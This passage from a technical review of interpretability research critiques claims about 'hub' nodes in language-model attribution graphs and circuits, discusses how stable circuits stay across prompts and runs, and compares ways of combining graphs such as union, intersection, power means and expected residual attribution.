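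The researchers intervened on the model but did not test hubs. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected a mistake by amplifying a feature that was not active enough. These examples show that individual features can cause errors, but they are not evidence that nodes with high degree or betweenness matter more than others, because the researchers chose the features for their activations and apparent meanings.

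He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to code in *CodeCircuit*. They made a graph for each line that Gemma-2-2B-it wrote in Python, Java or C++, and used GPT-4o to label the lines as correct or incorrect. Their classifier consistently beat baselines based on the model's outputs or hidden states. Correct and incorrect lines differed by about half a standard deviation in total active features. This difference could again come from length, since a line near the end of a program has more text before it and so more active features. Comparing lines at the same position would help to separate the effect of length from that of correctness.

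### Answers based on retrieved documents

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further and interpret the shape of the graphs. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents related to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The researchers used three datasets whose questions require facts from several passages. For each dataset, they collected 500 graphs for correct answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct and 500 for incorrect ones. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

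In one type of attribution graph, nodes represent tokens instead of features. Researchers trace effects between transcoder features in the usual way, then add up the effects between each pair of tokens. The formal definition gives each token a separate node in every layer. Using tokens as nodes makes the graph easier to relate to the text, but a token can become a hub by combining many unrelated features.

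They compared six measures:

| Measure | Correct answers, compared with incorrect |
|---|---|
| Longest directed path | Longer |
| Average degree | Higher |
| Density | Higher |
| Share of node triples with no edges | Lower |
| Share of triples in which two nodes feed a third | Higher |
| Highest PageRank of any node | Lower |

Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deep, well-connected computation, while incorrect ones come from shallow, fragmented computation that relies on a few dominant nodes. They found a similar pattern in Qwen-3 8B.

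The six measures are not independent, however. In a random forward-only graph where each pair of nodes has a 10 per cent chance of being connected, about 73 per cent of triples have no edges, and in 0.9 per cent two unconnected nodes feed a third. If the chance of a connection doubles to 20 per cent, these figures become 51 and 3.2 per cent, the average degree doubles, and the longest path tends to grow. A difference in density alone could therefore produce the first five results in the table.

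The lower maximum PageRank could come from graph size, because the PageRank scores in a graph add up to 1. The average score is 1 per cent in a graph of 100 nodes and 0.5 per cent in one of 200, so the highest score will usually be lower in the larger graph too. PageRank also favours late nodes, so a node may score highest just because it is close to the answer. The main text does not describe matching graphs by size or answer length. Comparing each graph with randomised versions of the same size and density would show whether those two properties account for the difference.

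The density difference could reflect better use of the documents, as Guo and colleagues suggest, but it could also be an effect of pruning.

Guo and colleagues' interpretation also conflicts with the one in *CodeCircuit*. They associate dominant hubs with errors, while *CodeCircuit* predicts that sound computation has stable, central features that coordinate the work and that errors occur where no such hub exists. Both could be right for their own tasks and types of node, but the disagreement makes it risky to treat a high or low concentration of hubs as a general sign of good reasoning.

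The graphs did fairly well as predictors. Guo and colleagues trained a neural network on half of the graphs to judge the language model's answers, then tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was on average 11.53 per cent higher than when the language model judged its own answers. But unlike the language model, the network was trained for this task on labelled examples. It also sums its representations of all the nodes, which gives it indirect access to graph size. The comparison doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on graph structure.

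They then tried to improve the model by changing its attention. In the early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their claim that the model attended too little to the question, but it does not test their claim about hubs, because the change affected whole regions of text, whether or not they contained a highly ranked node.

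### Hubs in a model of cells

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for hubs among nearly all the features in one layer of Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. Geneformer's tokens represent genes instead of words.

Kendiukhov defined edges by ablation. He switched off a feature in layer 5, ran the model on 20 cells, and measured the change in every feature in layers 6, 11 and 17. He drew an edge if the effect size was above 0.5 (half a standard deviation) and the effect met a minimum level of consistency. Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, his edges include indirect effects, so a layer-5 feature that affects a layer-17 feature only through layer 6 still has an edge to it.

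The 4,065 features had 1,393,850 edges in total, with a mean of 343 per feature, a median of 284 and a maximum of 2,138. Seventy-two features, or 1.8 per cent, had more than 1,000 edges. Kendiukhov describes this distribution as heavy-tailed and compares it to scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have far more connections than the rest.

The distribution is clearly uneven, but the published counts do not suggest that a few hubs dominate. Together with the counts for the top 20 features, they imply that the 72 best-connected features have between 6 and 7 per cent of all edges, which is three to four times their share of the features. The paper reports no statistical fit to a scale-free distribution and no null model. Features that are active more often or more strongly may affect more of the network when removed, so it would help to compare features with similar activity.

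An earlier study by Kendiukhov had traced only 30 layer-5 features, which he chose because they had clear biological labels. They had a mean of 1,737 edges, about five times the mean in the full trace. This might suggest that well-understood features are much better connected, but the two studies differed in other ways:

| | 30 selected features | 4,065 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
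| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Mean edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Mean edges per feature and layer | 145 | 114 |

Dividing the mean by the number of layers, as in the last row, removes most of the difference. The rest could come from the number of cells or from which layers each study measured, since effects weaken with distance. In the full trace, layer 6 received 50 per cent of the edges and layer 17 only 18 per cent.

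Kendiukhov also emphasises that 8 of the top 20 hubs had no biological label, so a search restricted to labelled features would have missed them. This is a good reason to trace every feature. But the hubs did not lack labels more often than other features, since 46 per cent of all features had none and a random group of 20 would include about nine unlabelled ones.

Kendiukhov ablated every feature to find the edges but did not test whether the hubs are essential to the model. A feature's edge count measures how many later features respond when it is ablated, and those responses may have little effect on the model's final predictions. He suggests that the model could be fragile to the removal of the roughly 70 main hubs. Testing this would require removing them together and comparing the damage with the effect of removing equally active features that have fewer edges.

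His experiments on groups of features show why edge counts can exaggerate a hub's importance. He removed eight sets of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. For features from the same biological pathway, the combined effect averaged 59 per cent of the sum of the three separate effects. At that rate, if removing each feature alone changed a later feature by 1 unit, removing all three would change it by about 1.8 units instead of 3.

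Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but features in a chain can produce the same result. If a layer-0 feature acts entirely through a layer-5 feature, removing either one has the same effect, and removing both has no further effect. Whether the features are redundant or form a chain, several of them can each have an edge for what is largely the same influence.

### Common words as hubs

In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) looked for hubs in language models and then removed them. They traced the tokens that contributed to an answer, then the tokens that contributed to those, and so on back to the question. They combined the results from many prompts into one graph per model and dataset. Each node is a particular token in a particular layer, so all occurrences of "the" at layer 20 share a node.

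In-degree was used to find nodes that merge information, and PageRank, with the edges reversed from the outputs, was used to find nodes that trigger reasoning. The pruning settings varied by model, with node and edge ratios of 0.5 and 0.4 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.9 and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, so raw degrees are not comparable between these two models.

The hubs were mostly very common tokens, such as "the", spaces, full stops and commas. This is expected from the way the graph is built, because a frequent token appears in more contexts and can collect connections from all of them, even if each occurrence has only a few. In Qwen3-0.6B, the in-degree of "the" also rose with depth, from 26 in layer 1 to 141 in layer 15 and 481 in layer 25 on one set of science questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 nodes by PageRank were all in the last two layers. Since in-degree and PageRank both favour late nodes,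 these rankings do not establish that the tokens have a special role.

The ablations provide more direct evidence. Dai and colleagues set each of the top nodes to zero and measured how often the model's answer changed:

| Model | Average, ranks 1–10 | Average, ranks 11–20 | Largest effect of any one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 25% | 84% |

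Higher-ranked nodes had larger effects, but the gap was small in the largest model. Token frequency could explain much of the gap, because muting a node changes the model at every occurrence of its token. In all three models, the node with the largest effect was the space token in the final layer. This is not surprising, because zeroing the final layer at a token removes information the model is about to use to predict the next token. The published comparison is between two groups of highly ranked nodes. A stronger test would compare each hub with a low-ranked node from the same layer whose token is equally common.

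Muting a token can also improve the answer. When Dai and colleagues muted the full stop at layer 25 on a problem about counting crayons, the model stopped including scissors in the total and got the right answer. When they muted "the" at layer 20 on another question, the model switched from English to Chinese partway through its explanation. Language switching was most common in the middle layers with high in-degree, whereas muting later layers was more likely to change the answer. These results suggest that the same token has different effects at different layers, which a graph with one node per token would not show.

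### Networks of attention heads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, built networks whose nodes are attention heads. These look like component graphs, but their edges are statistical and have no direction. Zhang and colleagues recorded the size of each head's output at every token while a model answered ten GSM8K questions. They then compared each pair of heads using two scores:

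- **Composition** measures information that is available only from the two heads together, and remains so at the next token.
- **Preservation** measures information that each head carries separately, and that both still carry at the next token.

As with other graphs built from correlations, an edge does not show that one head sends information to the other.

In a supplementary analysis of five models, Zhang and colleagues measured the networks' global efficiency and modularity. Global efficiency is high when strong connections form short paths between most pairs of nodes, and modularity is high when the network divides into separate groups. They describe the composition networks as more integrated and the preservation networks as more divided into groups, although the difference was less clear in Gemma3-12B. They do not base their main conclusions on this analysis.

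Their ablation experiment resembles a test of hubs. They scored each head by its average composition with all other heads minus its average preservation. A head's average edge weight is its strength divided by a constant, so this score ranks heads by the difference between their strengths in the two networks. They then removed heads cumulatively and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads that ranked highest for composition, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they started with the heads that ranked highest for preservation. They report the same ordering in all five models.

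This is better evidence than a comparison between two groups of hubs, because it includes random removal. However, the high-composition heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and the researchers' other experiments found that later computation depends most on those layers. Removing middle-layer heads might therefore do more damage regardless of their position in the network. Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from the experiment, which only partly addresses the problem. Choosing the random heads from the same layers as the high-composition heads would show whether a head's network strength helps predict the damage once its layer is known.

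## Do two prompts, or two runs, give the same graph?

Each of these rankings comes from one set of prompts and one run of the extraction method. If different prompts or a second run gave a different graph, the top-ranked node might change even though the model had not. Makou and colleagues measured how much component graphs vary in this way, and whether the variation reflects differences in what the model does.

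### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In the copying task, the same five words appear twice in the prompt, and the model has to repeat the word that followed them the first time. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second appearance of those five words.

The task doesn't depend on which words are used, so Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were. They sorted words by frequency in the Pythia models' training data and made four bands of 703 words, matched for word length. A fifth condition, the control, used words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often. For each condition they made three independent sets of prompts, or "draws", and ran ACDC on each draw in five models, which gave 75 circuits.

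They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. These are the averages, along with two measures of the shared core:

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Edges in all 15 circuits | Share of circuit accuracy from edges in all five conditions |
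|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 65.5% | 71.4% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 37.8% | 66.9% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 24.3% | 53.3% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 24.4% | 44.7% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 15.4% | 13.7% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band share only about 56 per cent of their edges, and two circuits for different bands share about 54 per cent. The differences between the two Jaccard columns, 0.013 to 0.032, are statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. But these differences are about as large as the ordinary variation from one pair of draws to another.

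The Jaccard values are hard to compare across models because dense circuits overlap more by chance. The smallest model's circuits keep 31 per cent of all edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.18. The largest model's circuits keep 2.8 per cent, and the index for random circuits of that size would be 0.014. The largest model's circuits therefore overlap much more than expected by chance, even though they have the lowest index in the table.

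Some of the variation occurs even when the prompts stay the same. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, Makou and colleagues repeated ACDC and got a different set of edges in each of the five models. The number of edges rose from 88 to 99 in the 160M model and from 405 to 429 in the largest.

### How much do the circuits share?

The fourth column of the table counts the edges that appear in every condition of every draw. Within a single draw, the edges common to all five conditions make up 73.7 per cent of a circuit in the smallest model and 27.2 per cent in the largest. This shared core is smaller across 15 circuits than across five because each extra circuit can remove edges from it but cannot add any. A published core size is therefore hard to interpret without the number of graphs used to compute it.

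This strict core performs poorly in large models (last column of the table). Makou and colleagues then relaxed the rule to keep edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. This closed at least 99 per cent of the performance gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70M parameters.

The rule strongly affects which edges are kept. Suppose ACDC has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a useful edge in each run, independently of the other runs. The edge will appear in at least three of five circuits 99 per cent of the time, in all five 59 per cent of the time, and in all 15 only 21 per cent of the time, so a strict core loses many such edges.

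The relaxed core can be almost as large as an average circuit, though, which makes it more like a cleaned-up circuit than a small backbone. In the agreement task, the cores had 28 to 367 edges, depending on the model, while the circuits averaged 30 to 386.

Nodes seem to be more stable than edges. The strict core is a single connected graph that contains 48 to 91 per cent of the circuits' nodes, including most of the heads known to copy. In the largest model, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer. Edges into and out of attention heads vary the most, which makes ranking heads by degree less reliable.

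### Phantom specialisation

Makou and colleagues found that only 1 to 2 per cent of "band-specific" edges, those found in just one condition, recurred in all three draws, while 87 to 93 per cent appeared in only one. If these edges were adaptations to common or rare words, ACDC should find the same ones each time it runs on the same band. Band-specific edges also tended to be marginal. When Makou and colleagues ranked all the edges in the largest model by EAP-IG score, 84 per cent of its band-specific edges fell outside a circuit-sized cut-off, compared with 28 per cent of its core edges.

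They then tested whether the edges in a band's circuit help that band more than they help other bands. Starting from the strict core, they added edges from one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. The share was 81 per cent in the smallest model and 93 to 96 per cent in the rest. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

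Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation because the circuits seem to specialise in different words but do the same job. They attribute it to the model having several interchangeable routes for copying, so that a tiny difference between prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. An edge from such a route helps with any words, because copying works the same way for all of them.

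Makou and colleagues describe the edges they added as band-specific, but their published numbers leave some doubt about this. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, to within 0.001, yet the paper also reports that edges found in one condition contribute a negligible amount. The test therefore probably added back every edge outside the core. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, which is still good evidence against specialisation, but it does not show that the rare, unstable edges are useful to any band.

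Direct comparisons of whole circuits support the main conclusion. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88 to 96 per cent accuracy on their own bands and 86 to 95 per cent on the others.

These averages hide an asymmetry. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common words, but circuits from the two bands of more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer words. The rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83 per cent on these words, so using the other circuits lowered the score by about 11 points. Circuit size could explain this, since circuits averaged 2,567 edges for the rarest band and 2,024 for the most common. In the agreement task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

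A little of the specialisation may also be real. Under the standard test, which gives excluded edges their corrupted values, edges helped their own band by 0.016 to 0.029 more than other bands. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the test, because it disappeared when they set excluded edges to zero. But that change also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, leaving little to compare. When they used average values instead, the advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, at least twice as large as under the standard test, but it varied too much to be statistically significant.

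### Can the test detect a real difference?

A failure to find specialisation is only informative if the method can find it when it exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt selected the rule. The first rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. The second was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

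Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer destroyed copying but left the memorised answers intact, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on these six:

| Comparison | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, two-rule task | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Circuit size alone would produce a Jaccard index of 0.14, so the circuits for the two rules have little in common. Edges specific to one rule also didn't help on the other, with a transfer of −6 per cent. The two Jaccard values differ by 0.58, many times more than any difference between frequency bands. This difference is more informative than the overlap itself, because the largest Pythia model's circuits have low overlap even when the task is unchanged.

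However, this was an easy test because the two rules relied on different types of component, and Makou and colleagues left out the one model in which both relied on attention. The result does not show that the method would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

Makou and colleagues also did not test whether features specialise. A head could copy rare words using one set of features and common words using another, yet have the same edges in a component graph. Combining token positions could also hide specialisation. A separate check of attribution scores found tiny differences between bands in the positions at which edges common to two circuits acted, but they did not test whether these differences affect the output.

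### Prompt families

The copying prompts all have the same layout, but Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) varied the layout and wording of the name task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, and found differences that are harder to dismiss. Their method, ACC++, makes a separate graph for each prompt from one forward pass. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer, then works backwards to find the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction.

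The graphs formed clusters, which Makou and colleagues call prompt families. GPT-2 Small had two, one for prompts where the correct name came first in the opening pair and one for prompts where it came second. Pythia-160M had more, and they differed by wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, one of the heads that copy the answer, appears in both families but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' labels describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, this signal cannot identify it, and the copying head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A language model wrote the labels, so the exact descriptions are uncertain, but the difference between the signals does not depend on them.

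A component graph could show this head as a hub with the same number of connections in both families, even though the way the model finds the name has changed. Graphs could also differ when the mechanism is the same. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on the other, so some of the differences between their clusters could be spurious.

There is limited evidence that wording can change what a circuit does. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular verbs when applied to another prompt. They argue that a single circuit for a whole task may be unattainable because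 the number of possible templates is unlimited. One failed transfer is weak evidence for this broad claim, and testing transfer between all the templates would be more convincing.

Individual heads can be more consistent across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head promoted words related to "cities" for both kinds of prompt when the task was to name a country's capital. The same head promoted words related to "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

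Circuits for different tasks can also have related functions even when they share few neurons. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) examines a Qwen model's circuits for cyclic sequences such as months, weekdays and musical notes. The median Jaccard index between the neurons in these circuits was 0.122, yet activity from one task could help repair the model's performance on another.

### Noise, or several right answers?

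Two circuits can differ because the measurements are noisy, or because more than one circuit in the model fits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the first possibility by patching every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean, but with EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation is in the model, and EAP's approximation adds more.

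Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and extracted a circuit from each sample using EAP-IG. The Jaccard index between circuits averaged 0.56 over three models and their tasks. It was about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between templates, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. The 0.56 and 0.80 are not directly comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out the agreement task.

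The choice of settings can matter even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and how it patched activations gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.086 against the typical one. But that circuit had ten edges and the typical one had 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36. When circuits have so few edges, including or excluding a few borderline ones can make two circuits look unrelated.

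Better estimates can reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues developed an edge score, CEAP, that tracks how each activation changes as one prompt gradually turns into the other. When they resampled the prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, but circuits still differed between templates.

When several circuits fit equally well, better measurement cannot show which one to choose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from the instability they measured, which is consistent with several right answers but could also come from limited data. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that both problems occur in models with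 up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Error bars for hubs

A node can remain a hub across runs even when its individual edges change, because its degree is a sum over many edges. Suppose a head has 100 possible connections, and each run includes each one independently with probability 0.5. The head's edges in two runs will have a Jaccard index of about 0.33, but its degree will usually be between 40 and 60. If most heads have a degree of 10, this head will stand out in every run.

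Its exact rank is less certain. If a second head has a 0.45 probability of keeping each of its 100 possible connections, it will have a higher degree than the first in more than a fifth of runs. This calculation assumes that edges are independent, which real edges are not, so the variation could be larger or smaller. Makou and colleagues do not report how stable their nodes' ranks are. They compared density, clustering and path length between frequency bands and found no significant differences.

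An analyst can measure the uncertainty by extracting the graph several times from fresh prompts and reporting the range of each node's rank, or how often each node ranks in the top ten. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. None of the averages for the five Pythia models reaches that level, although most of their circuits work well. A hundred resamples can also take a long time with ACDC, which took up to 3.5 hours for one circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.

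Three graphs per condition are too few to test whether a hub differs between two conditions. Six graphs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits put the three highest values of the hub's degree in the same group. Chance alone would therefore separate the conditions completely one time in ten. With five graphs per condition, there are 252 splits, and the probability falls to one in 126.

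Even a reliable change in a hub doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism has changed. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rare words have about a quarter more edges than those for common words, so the average component has a higher degree. An analyst could easily misread this as evidence that rare words need more connected hubs. Before claiming that the mechanism differs, the analyst would need to run each circuit on the other condition's prompts and show that it performs worse than a circuit of similar size found using those prompts.

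Calculating an attribution graph involves no greedy search and no sample of prompts, so running it twice on the same prompt with the same transcoder should give essentially the same graph. But another transcoder might not produce the same hubs. Testing this would require training a second transcoder on the same model with a different random seed, then matching features between the two. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features have the same phantom differences.

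## How should graphs be combined before measuring hubs or cores?

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so an analyst who wants to make claims about a task or a whole model has to combine many graphs. Lindsey and colleagues left this to future work, and there is still no standard method. The analyst has to decide which nodes count as the same across prompts, how to combine their edges, and whether to compute network measures before or after combining. Each choice can change which nodes rank as hubs.

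### Matching nodes across prompts

Component graphs are easy to match because a model has the same heads and MLP blocks on every prompt. Attribution graphs are harder to match, partly because token positions can differ between prompts. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the last word, "is," is eighth. Replacing "Dallas" with "Salt Lake City" makes it tenth, so a feature active at "is" would have a different node in each graph.

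The usual solution is to merge all of a feature's nodes on a prompt into one. Friedman and Song (2026) do this in *Circuit-Diff* to find features related to a particular fact. They edit the fact inside a model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and score each feature by how much its role in the attribution graph changes. To pool several phrasings of the same fact, they add up a feature's scores over all token positions, then divide by the prompt's median score so that no one prompt dominates. An analyst can merge edges in a similar way, preferably with separate totals for positive and negative weights so that they don't cancel. The merged graph still has no cycles, because every edge between features leads to a later layer.

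A bigger problem is that most features are missing from any given prompt. Even prompts with the same answer may share no relevant feature, as Ameisen and colleagues found with the twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during".

Suppose that four features share the job of promoting "during", each active on three of the twelve prompts and linked to the same five nodes. A rule that keeps only edges present on at least half of the prompts would delete all four features. Treating them as one group would instead give a node with five links on every prompt. The options for matching are:

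| Match by | Present on every prompt? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Yes | One node can do several unrelated jobs |
| Feature | Rarely | Features with the same job count as different nodes |
| Group of features | Often | The result depends on the grouping rule |
| Layer | Yes | There are too few nodes to find hubs |

Matching nodes by layer works for any two prompts, but a 26-layer model gives a graph of only 26 nodes, nearly all of them connected. The graph can show where in the model influence is concentrated, but not which features are responsible.

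Groups are more promising if the grouping rule finds features that do the same job. Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to related prompts, so the "Texas" group in one graph can correspond to the "Ohio" group in another. They ran their swap test on every ordered pair of the 50 states. The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8 per cent of the 2,450 cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features. For each pair they counted the best result from several combinations of groups, but the random features had the same advantage. This is good evidence that the groups have corresponding roles, but it does not show that their connections correspond.

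*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features using the attribution graphs themselves, with individual MLP neurons as the features. It compares two features by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote, then averages the similarity over the prompts where both remain after pruning. If two features never appear together, their similarity is zero. This is a serious drawback for combining prompts, because features that replace one another on different prompts most need grouping. The clustering step could still join them through a third feature that appears with both, but measuring every feature on the same set of related prompts, as Birardi and Paulo do, is more direct.

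The ADAG method rarely groups features with opposite effects. With 16 clusters, 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This is an advantage because a group mixing features that promote an output with features that suppress it could have many strong connections but almost no net effect.

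### Coarse or fine nodes?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the size of the nodes matters. They studied six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples of each task. For each example they took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attribution scores, then defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected on at least half of the examples. These are their results using EAP-IG:

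| Nodes | Share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (median) | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The last column compares the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed with the drop when another task's circuit is removed. For heads and MLP blocks the two drops are almost equal, so these circuits are consistent but not specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks but not consistent. The few neurons that do recur are still important on most tasks, where removing them did more damage than removing the same number of random neurons.

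Autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons. Component graphs are therefore better for finding general-purpose hubs, and feature graphs for finding task-specific hubs. Li and Subramani selected nodes, not edges, so their results do not show whether a node's degree is equally consistent.

Coarse nodes can also hide differences between prompts. When Franco and colleagues traced the name task in several languages, the model reused the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. An analyst would therefore see much the same graph in each language when matching components, but several different graphs when matching signals.

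### Union, intersection and average

Once the nodes match, the analyst needs a rule for combining edges. Consider two new features, G and S, that are both active on ten prompts. G links to three new partners each time, while S always links to the same five. If every link has a weight of 1, the rules give these results:

| Rule | G | S |
|---|---|---|
| Union: links present on any prompt | 30 | 5 |
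| Majority: links present on at least half of the prompts | 0 | 5 |
| Intersection: links present on every prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Average weights, then add up the strength | 3 | 5 |

G is the hub under a union but has no connections under an intersection. Both results are correct, because the union measures reach and the intersection measures stability. G has the wider reach, and a feature that broadcasts information to whichever parts of the model use it would look like G. S has more stable connections, as one would expect of a fixed step in an algorithm. Dividing a feature's number of distinct partners by its average number per prompt distinguishes the two, giving 10 for G and 1 for S.

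A union also grows with the number of prompts. If each possible edge has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on any one prompt, independently of the others, the union has a density of 0.40 after ten prompts and 0.92 after 50. Features that are active more often have more chances to gain connections, so they tend to become hubs even if they have few connections on any one prompt. One correction is to count every feature's connections over an equal number of prompts on which it is active. An intersection shrinks instead, like the strict core of Makou and colleagues' circuits. They recommend a majority rule for combining repeated extractions.

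Friedman and Song's tool offers a choice between rewarding consistency and rewarding strength. It combines a feature's scores on m prompts using a power mean:

((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

The power mean with ρ = 1 is the ordinary average. Friedman and Song's tool has a "breadth" setting, which uses ρ = ½, and a "peak" setting, which uses ρ = 2. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts, and another scores 5 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. The first has a power mean of 1 at every setting. The second gets 0.31 for breadth, 1.25 for the ordinary average and 2.5 for peak, so it ranks below the first for breadth and above it for the other two. Friedman and Song released the tool without evaluating it, so there is no evidence yet that either setting finds more important features.

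The tool also discards features whose activation rises after the edit on some phrasings and falls on others. This rule makes sense for finding features tied to one fact, but a similar rule could remove a general-purpose hub that promotes an answer on one prompt and suppresses it on another.

### Absent features

An average also depends on what the analyst does with prompts on which a feature is inactive. Suppose a common feature has a strength of 2 on all 100 prompts, and a rare one has a strength of 20 on five prompts:

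| Feature | Average over all prompts | Average over prompts where it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 2 | 2 |
| Rare | 1 | 20 |

A feature's average over all prompts equals its average over active prompts multiplied by the share of prompts on which it is active. The average over all prompts reasonably measures how much a feature contributes to the task overall. The average over active prompts is better for finding features that matter a lot when they appear, but it is less reliable for rare features. If thousands of features are each active on only one prompt, the top of the ranking will mostly be those with unusually high values on their one prompt. Publishing the share of active prompts next to either average would let readers see how the two averages differ.

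### Expected residual attribution

Analysts can also build one graph for the whole model from a transcoder's virtual weights, which do not depend on the prompt when no attention head is involved. Most of this graph is hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference. They examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

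Expected residual attribution (ERA) reduces the problem by multiplying each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only positions where the target is also active:

ERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ · E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

Vₛₜ is the virtual weight from the source to the target, E is an average over a large dataset, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and 1(aₜ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result resembles the average of many attribution graphs, but includes only effects within a token position.

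Low activations are often harder to interpret than high ones, so Ameisen and colleagues also use a target-weighted version, TWERA:

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

This multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, with more weight on positions where the target is more active.

The two measures can rank connections differently. Suppose a source is active at 10 of 100 positions, always with an activation of 4. It has a virtual weight of 0.5 to each of three targets, which have an activation of 2 whenever they are active:

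| Target | Positions where it is active | Positions shared with the source | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
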